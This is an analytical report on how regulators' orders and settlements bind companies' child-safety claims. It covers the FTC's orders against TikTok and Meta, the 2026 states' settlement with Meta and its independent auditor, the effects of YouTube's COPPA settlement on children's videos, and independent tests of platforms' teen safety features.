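Regulators therefore often require the safeguard as well. In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah settled a case against Aylo, Pornhub's owner, over its claims about blocking child sexual abuse material. The order requires Aylo to run a program to prevent such material and to verify that the people in its videos are adults who have consented, so Aylo cannot comply just by making fewer claims. The 1998 GeoCities order worked the same way. Such terms partly answer the objection that a company can escape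 deception law by promising less, although they bind only companies that a regulator has already caught.

A lot still depends on how the order describes the safeguard. A prevention program can have staff, a budget and a manual and still miss a great deal. An outsider can find out whether Aylo asks for proof of age, but would struggle to count the videos its checks miss.

Deletion is harder still to verify, since a deleted file looks the same from outside as a hidden one. Deletion rules can also have many exceptions, as in the parts of Meta's settlement quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2026). Once Meta has determined a user's age, it must delete the data from the age check within "a reasonable period of time", which the settlement does not define. It may keep some records longer to catch people who cheat. It may also keep data from children under 13 to train software that detects other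 children under 13, but not to target advertising.

The training exception is sensible, because software trained without any children's accounts would be bad at detecting them. But an order can also require a company to delete any AI model it trained on data it should not have had. Otherwise the company could delete the children's photos and keep the model trained on them. A regulator would find compliance difficult to confirm, because a trained model doesn't include a list of its training data and the regulator would have to rely on the company's records. The two sides might also disagree about whether the order covers a new model that the company built with help from the old one.

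FTC orders usually also require a compliance report, which someone at the company must swear is true under penalty of perjury. The oath gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing, but it does not help if nobody at the company knows about the problem. For example, an honest executive at Fenix might have sworn to the wrong challenge age for OnlyFans.

### What Meta agreed to do

Meta's settlement with the states took effect in late August 2026 and lasts ten years. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026), and a year to introduce the new age checks, so few of the deadlines had passed by early December.

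In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the state attorneys general and Meta cited the usual test for a settlement, which is whether it is fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide who was right. Courts presume that a settlement is valid if the two sides bargained at arm's length. But once they file it, neither side has any reason to point out its weaknesses. The FTC at least invites public comment when it settles a case through its own process.

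Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether the statements in the states' lawsuit were false.

Some of the terms are precise enough that a breach by Meta would be clear. For example, the age checks have maximum error rates. If Meta buys a method from another company, the method may mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15. Methods that Meta develops itself have looser limits of 14 and 7 percent after one year, which tighten to 10 and 5 percent after two. If an auditor tested Meta's own method on 1,000 fifteen-year-olds after two years, the method could mistake 50 of them for adults and still meet the standard.

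These rates exclude teenagers who deliberately fool the check. Gioino mentions that some children have done this by drawing on facial hair. The exclusion makes testing simpler, but a method could meet its target while many more teenagers got past it than the rate suggests. A parent who heard that the check catches 95 percent of fifteen-year-olds could easily assume that the figure includes those who try to fool it.

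Meta must also respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General. Like TikTok's claim that it checks every report, this requirement is easy to test but commits the company to little, since Meta could reply promptly and leave the post up.

Other terms give an auditor much less to measure. Meta must "maintain, review, and improve" its existing content protections for teenagers, and a very small improvement might be enough to comply. The settlement also does little about recommendations, the subject of the most damaging evidence in New Mexico. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized recommendations, but Fairplay told Gioino it was disappointed that the settlement did not by default turn off the algorithms "that connect kids to predators."

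*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a response from the privacy group EPIC, argues that much of the settlement merely requires Meta to "actually deliver on commitments it has already made". EPIC saw some value in that but meant it mostly as a criticism, since it thought those commitments had never addressed the root of the harm. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to make stated safeguards binding. Meta introduced many of its protections for teenagers voluntarily and could have withdrawn them at will, but now it cannot drop the ones in the settlement without breaching a court order.

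### The auditor

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years and produce five reports. Meta will choose and pay the auditor, but according to Tech Policy Press, a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must approve the choice. This makes it harder for Meta to look for a lenient reviewer, which companies could do under COPPA's safe harbor. However, an auditor that hopes for work from other technology companies may not want a reputation for being harsh.

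The auditor can see internal documents, communications and raw data relevant to Meta's compliance, unless they are legally privileged. It can interview staff and take its concerns directly to the states' committee. If it finds Meta has fallen short, Meta must prepare a plan to correct the problem. The settlement also protects employees who speak to the auditor, so someone in Frances Haugen's position could report a problem without giving documents to a newspaper. Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that whistleblowers from Meta were among those who considered the auditor a key part of the deal.

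Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, was more pessimistic. The day after the settlement, he told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that it was a "Trojan horse" for industry self-regulation, with no real disclosure of harm and no monitoring of internal data that he could see. Lawrence had had only an hour to review the settlement, and he was wrong about the monitoring. His criticism of disclosure is stronger, because the auditor's full reports will be confidential. The public will get only summaries, and could learn from them that Meta had met its targets but not how many teenagers had heard from a predator.

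EFF worries that the auditor will see too much. Meta will have to keep tracking what teenagers do on its apps to supply the figures, and the attorneys general have not ruled out using that data in other investigations. Some tracking is unavoidable, since nobody can measure how often a safeguard fails without recording what happened to the people it was supposed to protect. But totals would often be enough, and the settlement could have limited the auditor to totals unless the auditor had a reason to ask for more.

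The audits will also stop halfway through the ten-year term. After that, the states will depend more on complaints, tests by journalists and leaks.

Meta has been under an FTC privacy order since 2012 (Insurance Journal, 2024), and the order required regular outside assessments of its privacy program. The FTC nevertheless alleges that from 2018 to June 2020 the company misrepresented how much user information app developers could receive. In April 2018 Facebook announced that an app would stop receiving new data about anyone who had not used it for 90 days, but according to the FTC, this was false for some users.

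The allegation illustrates what a general assessment might miss, though it does not establish that an assessor was careless. An assessor who asks whether a company has a reasonable privacy program could read the policies, interview the staff and test a sample of the controls, and find no problem even though the 90-day cutoff failed for some users. To be confident of catching the failure, the assessor would have to start from Facebook's announcement and check whether the data stopped flowing.

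### The ban on false safety claims

Meta's new auditor does not have to make that kind of comparison. Clause II.E.4 of the settlement bars Meta from making false statements about how well its teen safety features work, but exempts this ban from the audit. If the states think Meta has broken the ban, they must give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a fix. They can enforce the ban only if a majority of their committee agrees. When announcing the settlement, the California Attorney General mentioned the ban but none of these conditions.

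Meta (2026) announced that it had agreed to protections including "default blocks from our apps at night", but the block does not cover messaging. Suppose Meta used the same words in an advertisement without mentioning the exception, and a mother who had seen it found her son messaging a stranger at 2 a.m. The auditor could correctly report that the block worked as the settlement requires, and would have no duty to look at the advertisement.

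The mother could complain to her state's attorney general. Most of the attorneys general who signed the settlement will not be on the committee. To use clause II.E.4, he would need the support of four of the committee's members if it had six. If those members were evenly split between the two political parties, he would need at least one vote from each party. Meta would then have a month to propose a change, such as adding a footnote.

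A false claim would therefore cost Meta little until somebody complained, and perhaps little afterwards if the company corrected it promptly. In terms of the deterrence condition, the audit exemption and the committee vote make Meta less likely to pay, and the opportunity to fix the claim may reduce the amount.

The states have other options. They released Meta from the claims in their lawsuit, but a release normally covers past conduct, so a state could presumably still sue under its own consumer protection law over a new false statement. It would not need the committee's permission, but it would have to build a new case. EFF also quotes a provision that lets any of the states go to court without delay if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires immediate action. A false claim about protection from predators might qualify, though Meta would probably argue that the conditions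 in clause II.E.4 still applied.

The committee could also compare Meta's public advertisements with what it learns from the audits about how well the features work. The auditor will not make this comparison. If the auditor found that one in ten 17-year-olds passed as adults while Meta was telling parents that the check caught everyone, the committee would have most of a deception case. But the attorneys general's offices would have to notice the difference themselves, on top of their other work.

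An auditor should check a company's numerical claims, even if there are reasonable arguments for leaving its other statements out of the audit. If Meta says that its age check catches 95 percent of fifteen-year-olds, the auditor should already know whether that is true. Other statements can be harder to audit. How a parent would understand an advertisement is partly a legal question, and an auditor who is good at testing software may not be good at answering it. Meta's executives also talk constantly to journalists and legislators, and the company might fairly object to an auditor reviewing every interview.

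The same exemption would be more damaging in an order against an AI developer. Many of a developer's safeguards are voluntary, so its own published promises may be the only standard it has to meet. An auditor could read the developer's internal test results and its public safety report without having to say whether they matched, even though that would be the most useful thing an auditor could tell the public.

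### The price of a settlement

The states had good reasons to compromise. Calvert (2026) reports in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the four states whose claims were on trial wanted roughly $200 billion and changes to the platforms. But they could have lost, and Meta would surely have appealed a large verdict. The settlement followed more than two years of talks that involved technical experts as well as lawyers. Calvert points out that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with the result.

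A company can also agree to terms that a court might be unable to order. Some critics of the national settlement say parts of it would be unconstitutional if a statute imposed them. Supporters can treat this as an advantage of settling, but EFF considers it a danger. Meta has agreed to keep certain kinds of content away from teenagers under rules that include one on restricted goods, which it has used to justify removing information about abortion medication. EFF fears that a state attorney general could now pressure Meta to interpret such rules more broadly, and that Meta would no longer have its First Amendment defenses.

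Other groups were willing to accept an imperfect deal. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the settlement included many of the protections the group had been fighting for. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that the changes were steps in the right direction "that weren't there yesterday".

This is a convincing defense of the time limits and the age checks, which teenagers should get within a year instead of after a long series of appeals. It is less convincing for clause II.E.4. The states gave up the chance of a verdict on whether Meta had misled the public, and on that issue they got a ban on something that was already illegal, which is harder for a state to enforce than its own law. They may have accepted a weak clause on statements to get a strong one on the auditor's access to data. If so, it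 was probably a good trade for teenagers in the states that signed, but it still relies largely on the people who caught Meta's earlier false claims to catch any new ones.

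## Companies that broke the law again after an order

In 2019 Musical.ly, the lip-syncing app that became TikTok, agreed to a court order that barred it from collecting young children's data without a parent's consent. In 2024 the federal government sued TikTok, alleging that the company began breaking the order shortly after it took effect.

### Three grades of repeat violation

The most serious kind of repeat violation is a breach of an existing order, because a court or agency had already told the company what to do. A new case involving children, against a company that settled or lost an earlier one, is less serious if the new conduct falls outside the old order or a different government is suing. The least serious kind is a later case on another subject, such as a privacy case against a company that has already paid over child safety. A company with dozens of products may well face a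 few such cases even if it is fairly careful.

Whether a company's later conduct breaches an order depends partly on how lawyers drafted the order. Musical.ly's order banned any violation of the COPPA Rule, so every later violation of the rule would also breach the order. If the order had banned only one way of collecting data, a later violation that used another method could have led to a new case instead.

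A later case can also concern earlier conduct. New Mexico won its privacy case against Meta after its child safety verdict, but the privacy case concerned a scandal that became public in 2018. Similarly, most states were already suing Meta over child safety when New Mexico filed its own suit in 2023. The New Mexico verdict and the states' settlement largely concern the same years, so it would be wrong to count one as a repeat of the other.

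A simple count of cases can't show how often companies under orders break the law again, because regulators may catch more of the offenders they are already watching. Suppose that 100 companies are under orders and 100 similar companies are not, and that 20 in each group break the law. If regulators catch 60 percent of the offenders under orders but only 10 percent of the others, they will bring 12 cases against the first group and two against the second. The companies under orders will look six times as likely to offend, even though both groups offended at the same rate. If the orders had halved the number of offenders in the first group to ten, those companies would still look three times as likely to offend.

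This bias applies to TikTok's case. According to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the FTC's investigation began with a review of the company's compliance with the 2019 order. A rival under no order would not have had such a review.

The count of repeat violations is also low partly because some violations stay hidden, even at companies under orders, and some companies, like Toysmart and Yolo, close before they can offend again. Most cases settle without a finding of liability, so a "repeat violation" is often only a repeat allegation. A fairer comparison would test companies with and without orders in the same way, as Reyes and colleagues did with Android apps, but it would cover only violations that outsiders can see.

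### The order against Musical.ly

Musical.ly launched in 2014 and had 65 million registered accounts in the United States by the time of the order, according to the FTC (2019). PPC Land (2026) reported that until October 2016, the app had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, whom a user could then message. In December 2016, the company's chief executive, Alex Zhu, told an industry conference that many of the app's top users were under 13.

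The company had also received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had opened accounts without their knowledge. When someone pointed out that many of its most popular users looked under 13, it e-mailed 46 of them and told them to edit their profiles to say that a parent or manager ran the account, but it did not check who answered. An advertising industry body, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, concluded in March 2018 that the app was violating COPPA, and referred the company to the FTC when it refused to comply. Industry self-regulation worked better here than it had with the privacy seals on children's apps.

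ByteDance, a Chinese company, had bought Musical.ly in late 2017 and merged it into TikTok in August 2018, so the order bound a company whose main product was already called TikTok. The order imposed a $5.7 million penalty, permanently banned violations of the COPPA Rule, and required the company to delete data it had collected from children without consent.

The proposed *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in February 2019, required the company to submit one sworn compliance report after a year and sworn reports on the deletion of data. For ten years, the company also had to give sworn notice of changes in its corporate structure and create compliance records, keeping each for five years. These terms are less demanding than those reported by PPC Land, which followed the government's description in saying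 that the order required ten years of sworn compliance reports.

The government could at any time demand further sworn reports, documents and testimony on 14 days' notice, and its investigators could pose as ordinary users. But the order did not provide for an independent auditor, so nobody outside the government had a duty to check on the company. The order also did not ban false statements about safety in general. The government's later case against TikTok was therefore about whether the company had met its duties, and is only indirect evidence of how well an order against false statements would work.

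### Outsiders find a problem within fourteen months

TikTok's one scheduled compliance report was due in late March 2020. About seven weeks later, 20 advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate. In Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy's *Complaint and Request for Investigation of TikTok* (2020), they said they had found many children under 13 with regular accounts, some with videos from 2016 still online. The order required TikTok to delete those videos unless a parent had consented. The groups wrote that TikTok never asked for a parent's contact details, so it had no way to get that consent.

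TikTok had created a limited account for younger children that did not let them share videos with others. The groups thought this encouraged children to lie about their age, and a child who had told the truth could register again with a different birthday. The groups discovered this through public profiles, press reports and the app itself, without needing a leak.

The government sued more than four years later, in August 2024. It alleged that TikTok had knowingly let millions of children under 13 use the main app. According to the FTC, as of 2020 TikTok kept an account it knew belonged to a young child unless the child had explicitly admitted being under 13 and the account met other rigid conditions. Its reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account. Children could also avoid the age question by signing in through Google or Instagram, and TikTok labeled millions of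 the resulting accounts "age unknown".

Some employees had noticed the risk. In September 2021, a compliance employee wrote in an online chat, "We can get in trouble … because of COPPA." In another message quoted in the complaint, the executive responsible for child safety told TikTok's then chief executive that the company already had all the information it needed to delete a child's data when a parent asked. TikTok still made parents fill in a second form, and kept the data if they didn't.

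TikTok replied that it was proud of its efforts to protect children, offered "stringent safeguards" and proactively removed suspected underage users (Fortune, 2024). A Justice Department official called the defendants "repeat offenders" when he announced the lawsuit, but no court has ruled on the government's allegations. The defendants had neither admitted nor denied the first set, and the second set never went to trial.

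### A settlement that paid for an end to oversight

The Justice Department settled with TikTok and ByteDance on August 21, 2026. TikTok admitted no wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TikTok agreed to pay $400 million, $100 million of which depended on a court lifting the 2019 order. The settlement required no changes in how the company treats children.

TikTok's $400 million settlement with the Justice Department placed unusually light requirements on the company's conduct, even though the government had accused it of ignoring an earlier order. Two FTC settlements with other companies required more. The 2022 settlement with Epic Games required the company to turn off voice and text chat for children and teenagers by default. The 2025 settlement with Disney, reached under the current chairman, required a program to review whether videos should carry a children's label. Fairplay's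 *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) called the TikTok settlement a "sweetheart deal".

The government may also have missed a better settlement. MLex (2026) reported that TikTok offered $1 billion and changes to how it treated young users in 2024, but that the Biden administration refused because it wanted more. MLex could not confirm what changes TikTok had offered, so they may have been weak. But if the report is right, TikTok saved at least $600 million by waiting two years for a different administration.

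Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, offers two interpretations of the conditional $100 million. The government may have got an extra $100 million in return for trying to lift the order, or the sum may be what release from the order was worth to TikTok. Either way, the government would collect the money only if it persuaded a judge that TikTok no longer needed supervision. The government's motion did not mention the amount, and because TikTok supported the motion, nobody in the case had a reason to oppose it.

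### The argument about new ownership

The government mainly argued that TikTok had become a different company. A 2024 law aimed at foreign-controlled apps required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. In January 2026 a new joint venture with majority American ownership took over, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The government described the venture as a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed" and argued that it should not have to answer for what a foreign-owned company did between 2014 and 2018. COPPA itself would still apply to the venture.

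The order expressly bound Musical.ly's successors, and with good reason, since a company could otherwise escape an order by reorganizing. It is fair to argue that a company that buys a business to clean it up should not have to carry every restriction on the previous owner forever. But that argument leaves out the years after 2018, when, according to the government's lawsuit, TikTok broke the order while it was in force.

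TikTok supported the motion with a sworn statement from an employee, Camerin Hunt. She described a project called Age Gate 100, in which TikTok asked every user without a recorded date of birth to provide one, and banned those who did not respond or who gave an age under 13. She also said that TikTok used AI to look for signs of young children in captions and messages, and employed hundreds of people trained to find underage users.

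These are real improvements if the description is accurate, but they offer little support for the ownership argument. TikTok ran Age Gate 100 in 2023 and 2024, when ByteDance still controlled the company and the order was in force. PPC Land also noted that the filing included no figures for how many young children remained on the app or how many bans were mistakes. As with Meta's age checks, a judge would need an error rate to know whether the system worked.

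Judge George Wu said in a tentative ruling on September 18 that he would deny the motion (Rijo, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*, 2026). Without more detail, he wrote, the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy" (CP24, *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, 2026).

At a hearing three days later, Wu said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department had asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described this as a rejection of the whole settlement, but the motion concerned only the 2019 order, and the other $300 million did not depend on it. Wu's tentative ruling left the government free to try again with better evidence, but no second attempt had been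 reported by early December.

The government had argued that judges should not second-guess its enforcement decisions. Under Wu's position, a new administration can decline to enforce an old order but cannot cancel it without giving a judge a reason, so a later administration could still enforce it.

### What TikTok would gain if a judge lifted the order

If TikTok violated COPPA today, the government could ask the court that issued the order to hold the company in contempt. The court still has authority over the case, and the government can demand documents without starting a new investigation. The government would still have to prove the violation, but the judge could then impose fines and order TikTok to comply.

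Without the order, the government would need a new investigation and then a new lawsuit, which TikTok could ask a judge to dismiss. TikTok could also stop keeping the records the order requires, which might be the best evidence of a violation. The order's ten-year duties expire in March 2029, but ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* points out that the ban on violating COPPA and the government's power to demand evidence have no end date.

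Having an order to enforce has made less difference in practice than it might seem. The government filed a new lawsuit in 2024 even though it already had an order, and it could seek civil penalties under COPPA with or without one.

Lifting an order against false statements would matter more than lifting TikTok's, because the company would then generally face no federal civil penalty for its next false statement. An AI developer under an order about its safety claims could therefore have a stronger reason than TikTok to pay to have the order lifted.

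### Facebook's orders

Facebook's history with the FTC shows how much an order can add to the law against false statements. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had repeatedly misled users about their privacy. Users could limit their information to "friends", for example, but apps their friends used could still get it. Facebook paid nothing, but the order banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

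In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken an earlier order, partly by again misleading users about what data their friends' apps could collect. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, though its false statements were not obviously much worse than those in the first case, which carried no civil penalty. Most of the difference came from the order, which made further violations of this kind subject to civil penalties.

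The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. The majority thought it was better than anything the agency could have won in court. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it left Facebook's financial incentives intact and protected its executives. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have preferred to take the company and Mark Zuckerberg to court.

The dispute first involved children in May 2023, when the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the agency's orders again. One allegation concerned Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had told parents that their children could talk only to contacts they had approved, but until 2019 some children could join group chats and video calls with unapproved people. Like NGL's claim about its filter, this was a false statement about child safety, and Meta made it while already under an order.

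The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy program complied with the order. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the process but doubted that the FTC had shown a strong enough connection between the violations and the ban on using minors' data. His doubt was reasonable, because a flaw in an app for young children does not obviously justify a rule about advertising to 17-year-olds on Instagram.

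Meta asked courts to stop the proceeding, but judges refused in 2023 and again in 2024. The FTC had not reached a final decision when its leadership changed in January 2025. The main new restrictions on how Meta treats teenagers came instead from the consent judgment that the state attorneys general and Meta asked a federal judge to approve in August 2026.

### The repeat cases compared

The table applies the three grades to TikTok and Meta. A company can appear under more than one grade. Several of the later cases are based on allegations that no court has ruled on.

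| Company | Earlier case | Later case | Grade | What the later case was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2019 order on children's data | 2024 federal lawsuit | Breach of an order | Duties | $300 million, plus $100 million if a judge lifts the order |
| TikTok | 2019 order on children's data | Texas lawsuit | New children's case | False statements | Judge ruled for Texas in September 2026 on part of the case |
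| Facebook | 2012 order on privacy claims | 2019 federal case | Breach of an order, not mainly about children | Mostly false statements | $5 billion |
| Meta | 2012 order and its 2020 replacement | 2023 FTC proposal | Breach of an order, partly about children | Both | No final decision by January 2025 |
| Meta | March 2026 child safety verdict in New Mexico | New Mexico privacy case | Another subject | False statements | $25 billion, which Meta may get reduced on appeal |

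The Texas ruling is the TikTok case most relevant to safety claims. Judge Cory Liu decided, without a trial on the issue, that the company had misled consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content, according to MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the Justice Department had cited TikTok's improvements as a reason to end federal oversight. The judge and the department could both be correct, since TikTok may have misled consumers in earlier years and improved since.

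### Why an order might fail

One explanation, which fits TikTok well, is that the first penalty was too small. ByteDance had paid nearly $1 billion for Musical.ly, and the $5.7 million penalty was about 0.6 percent of that price. When the penalty was announced, FTC chairman Joe Simons called it a reminder that the agency would not tolerate companies that "flagrantly ignore the law". Five years later the FTC accused TikTok of flagrantly violating the same law.

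But a company deciding whether to obey an order should care more about the penalty it expects for violating it than about past penalties. TikTok's reported $1 billion offer suggests that by 2024 it expected a large one. The Facebook cases cannot show whether a very large penalty deters violations, because most of the conduct the FTC complained about in 2023 happened before the $5 billion settlement or within a year after it.

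The evidence for weak monitoring is stronger. TikTok had to submit only one scheduled report on its overall compliance, and the advocacy groups found apparent violations soon after it was due. FTC staff had the power to check. They could have opened accounts as ten-year-olds, demanded the company's rules for reviewing underage users, and questioned the people who applied them. They may have done some of this early on without the public knowing, because FTC investigations are normally secret. Even so, a child who joined TikTok at nine when the groups complained was 13, and no longer covered by COPPA, by the time the government sued.

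Slow monitoring also lets the gains from a violation grow and gives the company time to wait for friendlier officials. An independent auditor with a fixed schedule, like the one Meta must now hire, should shorten the delay for anything the auditor is allowed to examine. Audits may not prevent violations, though, because the 2012 order required Facebook to get outside assessments and the company still ended up paying $5 billion for breaking it.

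A third possible explanation, that products change faster than orders, accounts for little of what happened at TikTok. The order covered any website or online service the company ran, and the duty to ask a parent first was the same in 2024 as in 2019. Signing in through Google was a new way around the age question, but anyone could see it was a problem under the existing rules.

The explanation fits Facebook better, since it introduced Messenger Kids five years after its first order. The order's ban on misrepresentations covered the new app, but an assessor reviewing the company's existing products would not have known to test the app's group chats. This is presumably why the FTC wanted Meta to get an assessor's confirmation before each launch. Such a requirement would be slow and expensive for a company that changes its products every week, but more practical for one that releases a major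 AI model a few times a year.

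## What changed for children and in company wording

An order can bind a company without making children any better off, and researchers have checked this only narrowly. Economists measured what happened to children's videos after YouTube's 2019 settlement, and computer scientists tested whether platforms' advertised safety features work. Neither group measured whether fewer children were bullied or groomed.

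### Children's videos after the YouTube settlement

In September 2019 YouTube settled FTC charges that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020 it required channel owners to say which of their videos were "made for kids". On those videos it stopped showing ads based on a viewer's past behavior and turned off features such as comments and notifications. Creators were alarmed because some who had tried switching off personalized ads had seen their ad prices fall by 60 to 90 percent.

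Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared channels that made children's videos with channels that didn't, which the new rules didn't cover. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect every channel. If children's channels went from ten videos a month to nine while the others went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect would be a loss of two videos a month.

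The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels produced 18 percent less content because of the changes, and that their views fell by 20 percent. The proportion of original content fell by 9 percent and manual captioning by 28 percent. Together, the falls in output and originality imply about a quarter less original material (0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75). Channels that had mixed children's videos with others cut the children's share by more than a third, according to the 2024 draft.

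The pandemic began two months after the new rules took effect, which would distort the comparison if it changed children's viewing more than adults'. Some viewers may also have moved from children's channels to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the fall in views. But Johnson and colleagues cite a separate study by Kircher and Foerderer, which found a similar drop in output among 1,676 educational channels.

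YouTube also removed viewer features from children's videos and built software to look for mislabeled ones, neither of which the settlement required, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Johnson and colleagues could not separate the effects of losing those features and losing personalized ads, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the FTC's requirements rather than YouTube's own choices.

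These figures measure the settlement's downsides. The settlement was meant to protect privacy, but the researchers counted videos and views, not how much data YouTube collected. Children who moved to videos without the label may have gained no privacy. Some creators also left the label off. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) found that most channels hosting disturbing videos aimed at children were not set to "made for kids", possibly because they also posted other content.

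The case rested on a COPPA duty, so it is good evidence that enforcement can change what a platform does, but not that enforcing the law against false statements can do so.

### Testing Instagram's promises

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who testified in New Mexico, tested Instagram's teen safety features in March 2025. He repeated the tests that summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of safety announcements, using accounts that posed as teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers.

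In Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), testers rated 30 of 47 features (64 percent) red, meaning that the feature was gone or that someone could get around it in under three minutes. They rated nine yellow, meaning that the feature worked but had serious limitations, and eight green. Daily Sabah reported that the features that worked included a nighttime "quiet mode" and a rule that parents must approve changes to a child's settings.

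The 64 percent figure does not measure how many of Meta's claims were false, because a teenager may be able to dodge a time limit that Meta described accurately. The messaging test comes much closer to what a regulator would need. Meta had said that adults could not message teenagers who did not follow them, but in March an adult test account did so. By the second round Meta seemed to have fixed the problem, though the messages already sent were still there.

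Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. The groups behind the report are not neutral, since Fairplay campaigns for new legislation and bereaved parents founded two of the others. But the testers published their scoring rules and recorded their screens, so Meta could have challenged individual results. The main limitation, acknowledged in the report, is that the testers did not measure how often teenagers came to harm.

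### A wider test in 2026

Researchers from the same two universities then tested 86 features on four platforms. The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a nonprofit, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* A feature passed if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it. Only 35 passed. Duffy reported failure rates of 73 percent for Snapchat, 66 percent for Instagram, 55 percent for YouTube and 50 percent for TikTok in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*.

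Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* divides the 51 failures into nine missing features, 34 broken ones, and eight that worked but were hard to find in the settings. A company can truthfully describe a feature that is hard to find, which leaves 43 features, half of those tested, that might support a claim of deception. The number is probably lower, because "broken" includes features that were merely easy to get around.

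The companies disputed the findings. Testers had posted bullying comments between two teen accounts on Instagram and never saw the advertised prompt to reconsider. Instagram replied that the prompt does not appear when the two users follow each other. That may be true, but bullies often know their victims, and parents would want to know about the exception in advance. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said teenagers were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact, but its statement to Duffy included no figures.

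Instagram's failure rate was about the same in both tests, but the researchers tested different features and scored them differently, so the similar rates don't show that nothing improved. One safeguard that failed in the first test worked in 2026, when Instagram blocked adults from starting conversations with teenagers who did not follow them, as Meta had promised. The first test may have prompted the repair, or Meta may have found the fault on its own.

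### Since the Meta settlement

No independent test of Instagram or Facebook seems to have appeared between the August 2026 settlement and early December. There was little to test, because the first change came only in December. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its recommendation algorithm that month. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) points out that adults did not get the same choice, which suggests that Meta would not have offered it to teenagers without the settlement.

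How much the option helps will depend on how many teenagers choose it. Few families had turned on TikTok's parental controls when Ofcom asked. PPC Land reported that Meta must offer teenagers the option every 90 days unless they turn off the reminders. Those reminders may increase use.

### Companies that changed their words

A company accused of a false statement can improve the safeguard or change the statement. Changing the statement is usually cheaper. The table shows three cases with dates.

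| Company | Earlier wording | What came between | Later wording | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGL | Fake messages that appeared to come from friends | Complaints in 2022 | August 2022: a line saying "team NGL" had sent them | The messages continued |
| Meta, content for teenagers | October 2025: "guided by the PG-13 rating" | A cease-and-desist letter two weeks later | December 2025: "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" | Meta said its policies were not changing |
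| Meta, teen protections in general | September 2024: "peace of mind that their teens are safe" | State lawsuits and a trial | August 2026: "only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube do the same | Meta agreed to new limits |

The PG-13 case is the clearest. The Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film rating system and owns the PG-13 trademark, complained that Meta's comparison of Instagram teen accounts to PG-13 was "literally false and highly misleading", according to Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*. A panel of parents watches every film in full before rating it, and nobody does that for Instagram posts. Meta changed its announcement about nine weeks after publishing it, and in March 2026 it agreed to use the term much less and to state that the association was "not rating any content on Instagram", according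 to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026).

This was much faster than most regulators manage, probably because the association was protecting a valuable trademark. Parents got a more accurate description, but teenagers' feeds did not change. Meta had weakened its claim about its 13-plus content settings, but five months later the states' settlement required it to keep those settings as the default for teenagers.

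The contrast between Meta's 2024 and 2026 statements is weaker evidence. The statements concern different features, and Meta had another reason to say that its protections were not enough on their own, since it wanted its competitors to accept the same limits.

Other companies also sound cautious once they are sued. When Louisiana sued the gaming platform Roblox in August 2025, Roblox (2025) responded that "No system is perfect and bad actors adapt to evade detection". We can't call this a retreat without an earlier statement to compare it with. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that Roblox had assured the public its platform was safe and began changing its policies only after its legal troubles mounted. If that is true, the lawsuits changed Roblox's policies as well as its wording.

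Sometimes a company removes a safeguard but continues to list it. Meta's list of tools "to help support teens and parents" still included "Take a Break" in 2025, although Meta had discontinued it. A parent would probably read the page as a list of what Instagram offers now, though Meta could say it is an archive of press releases.

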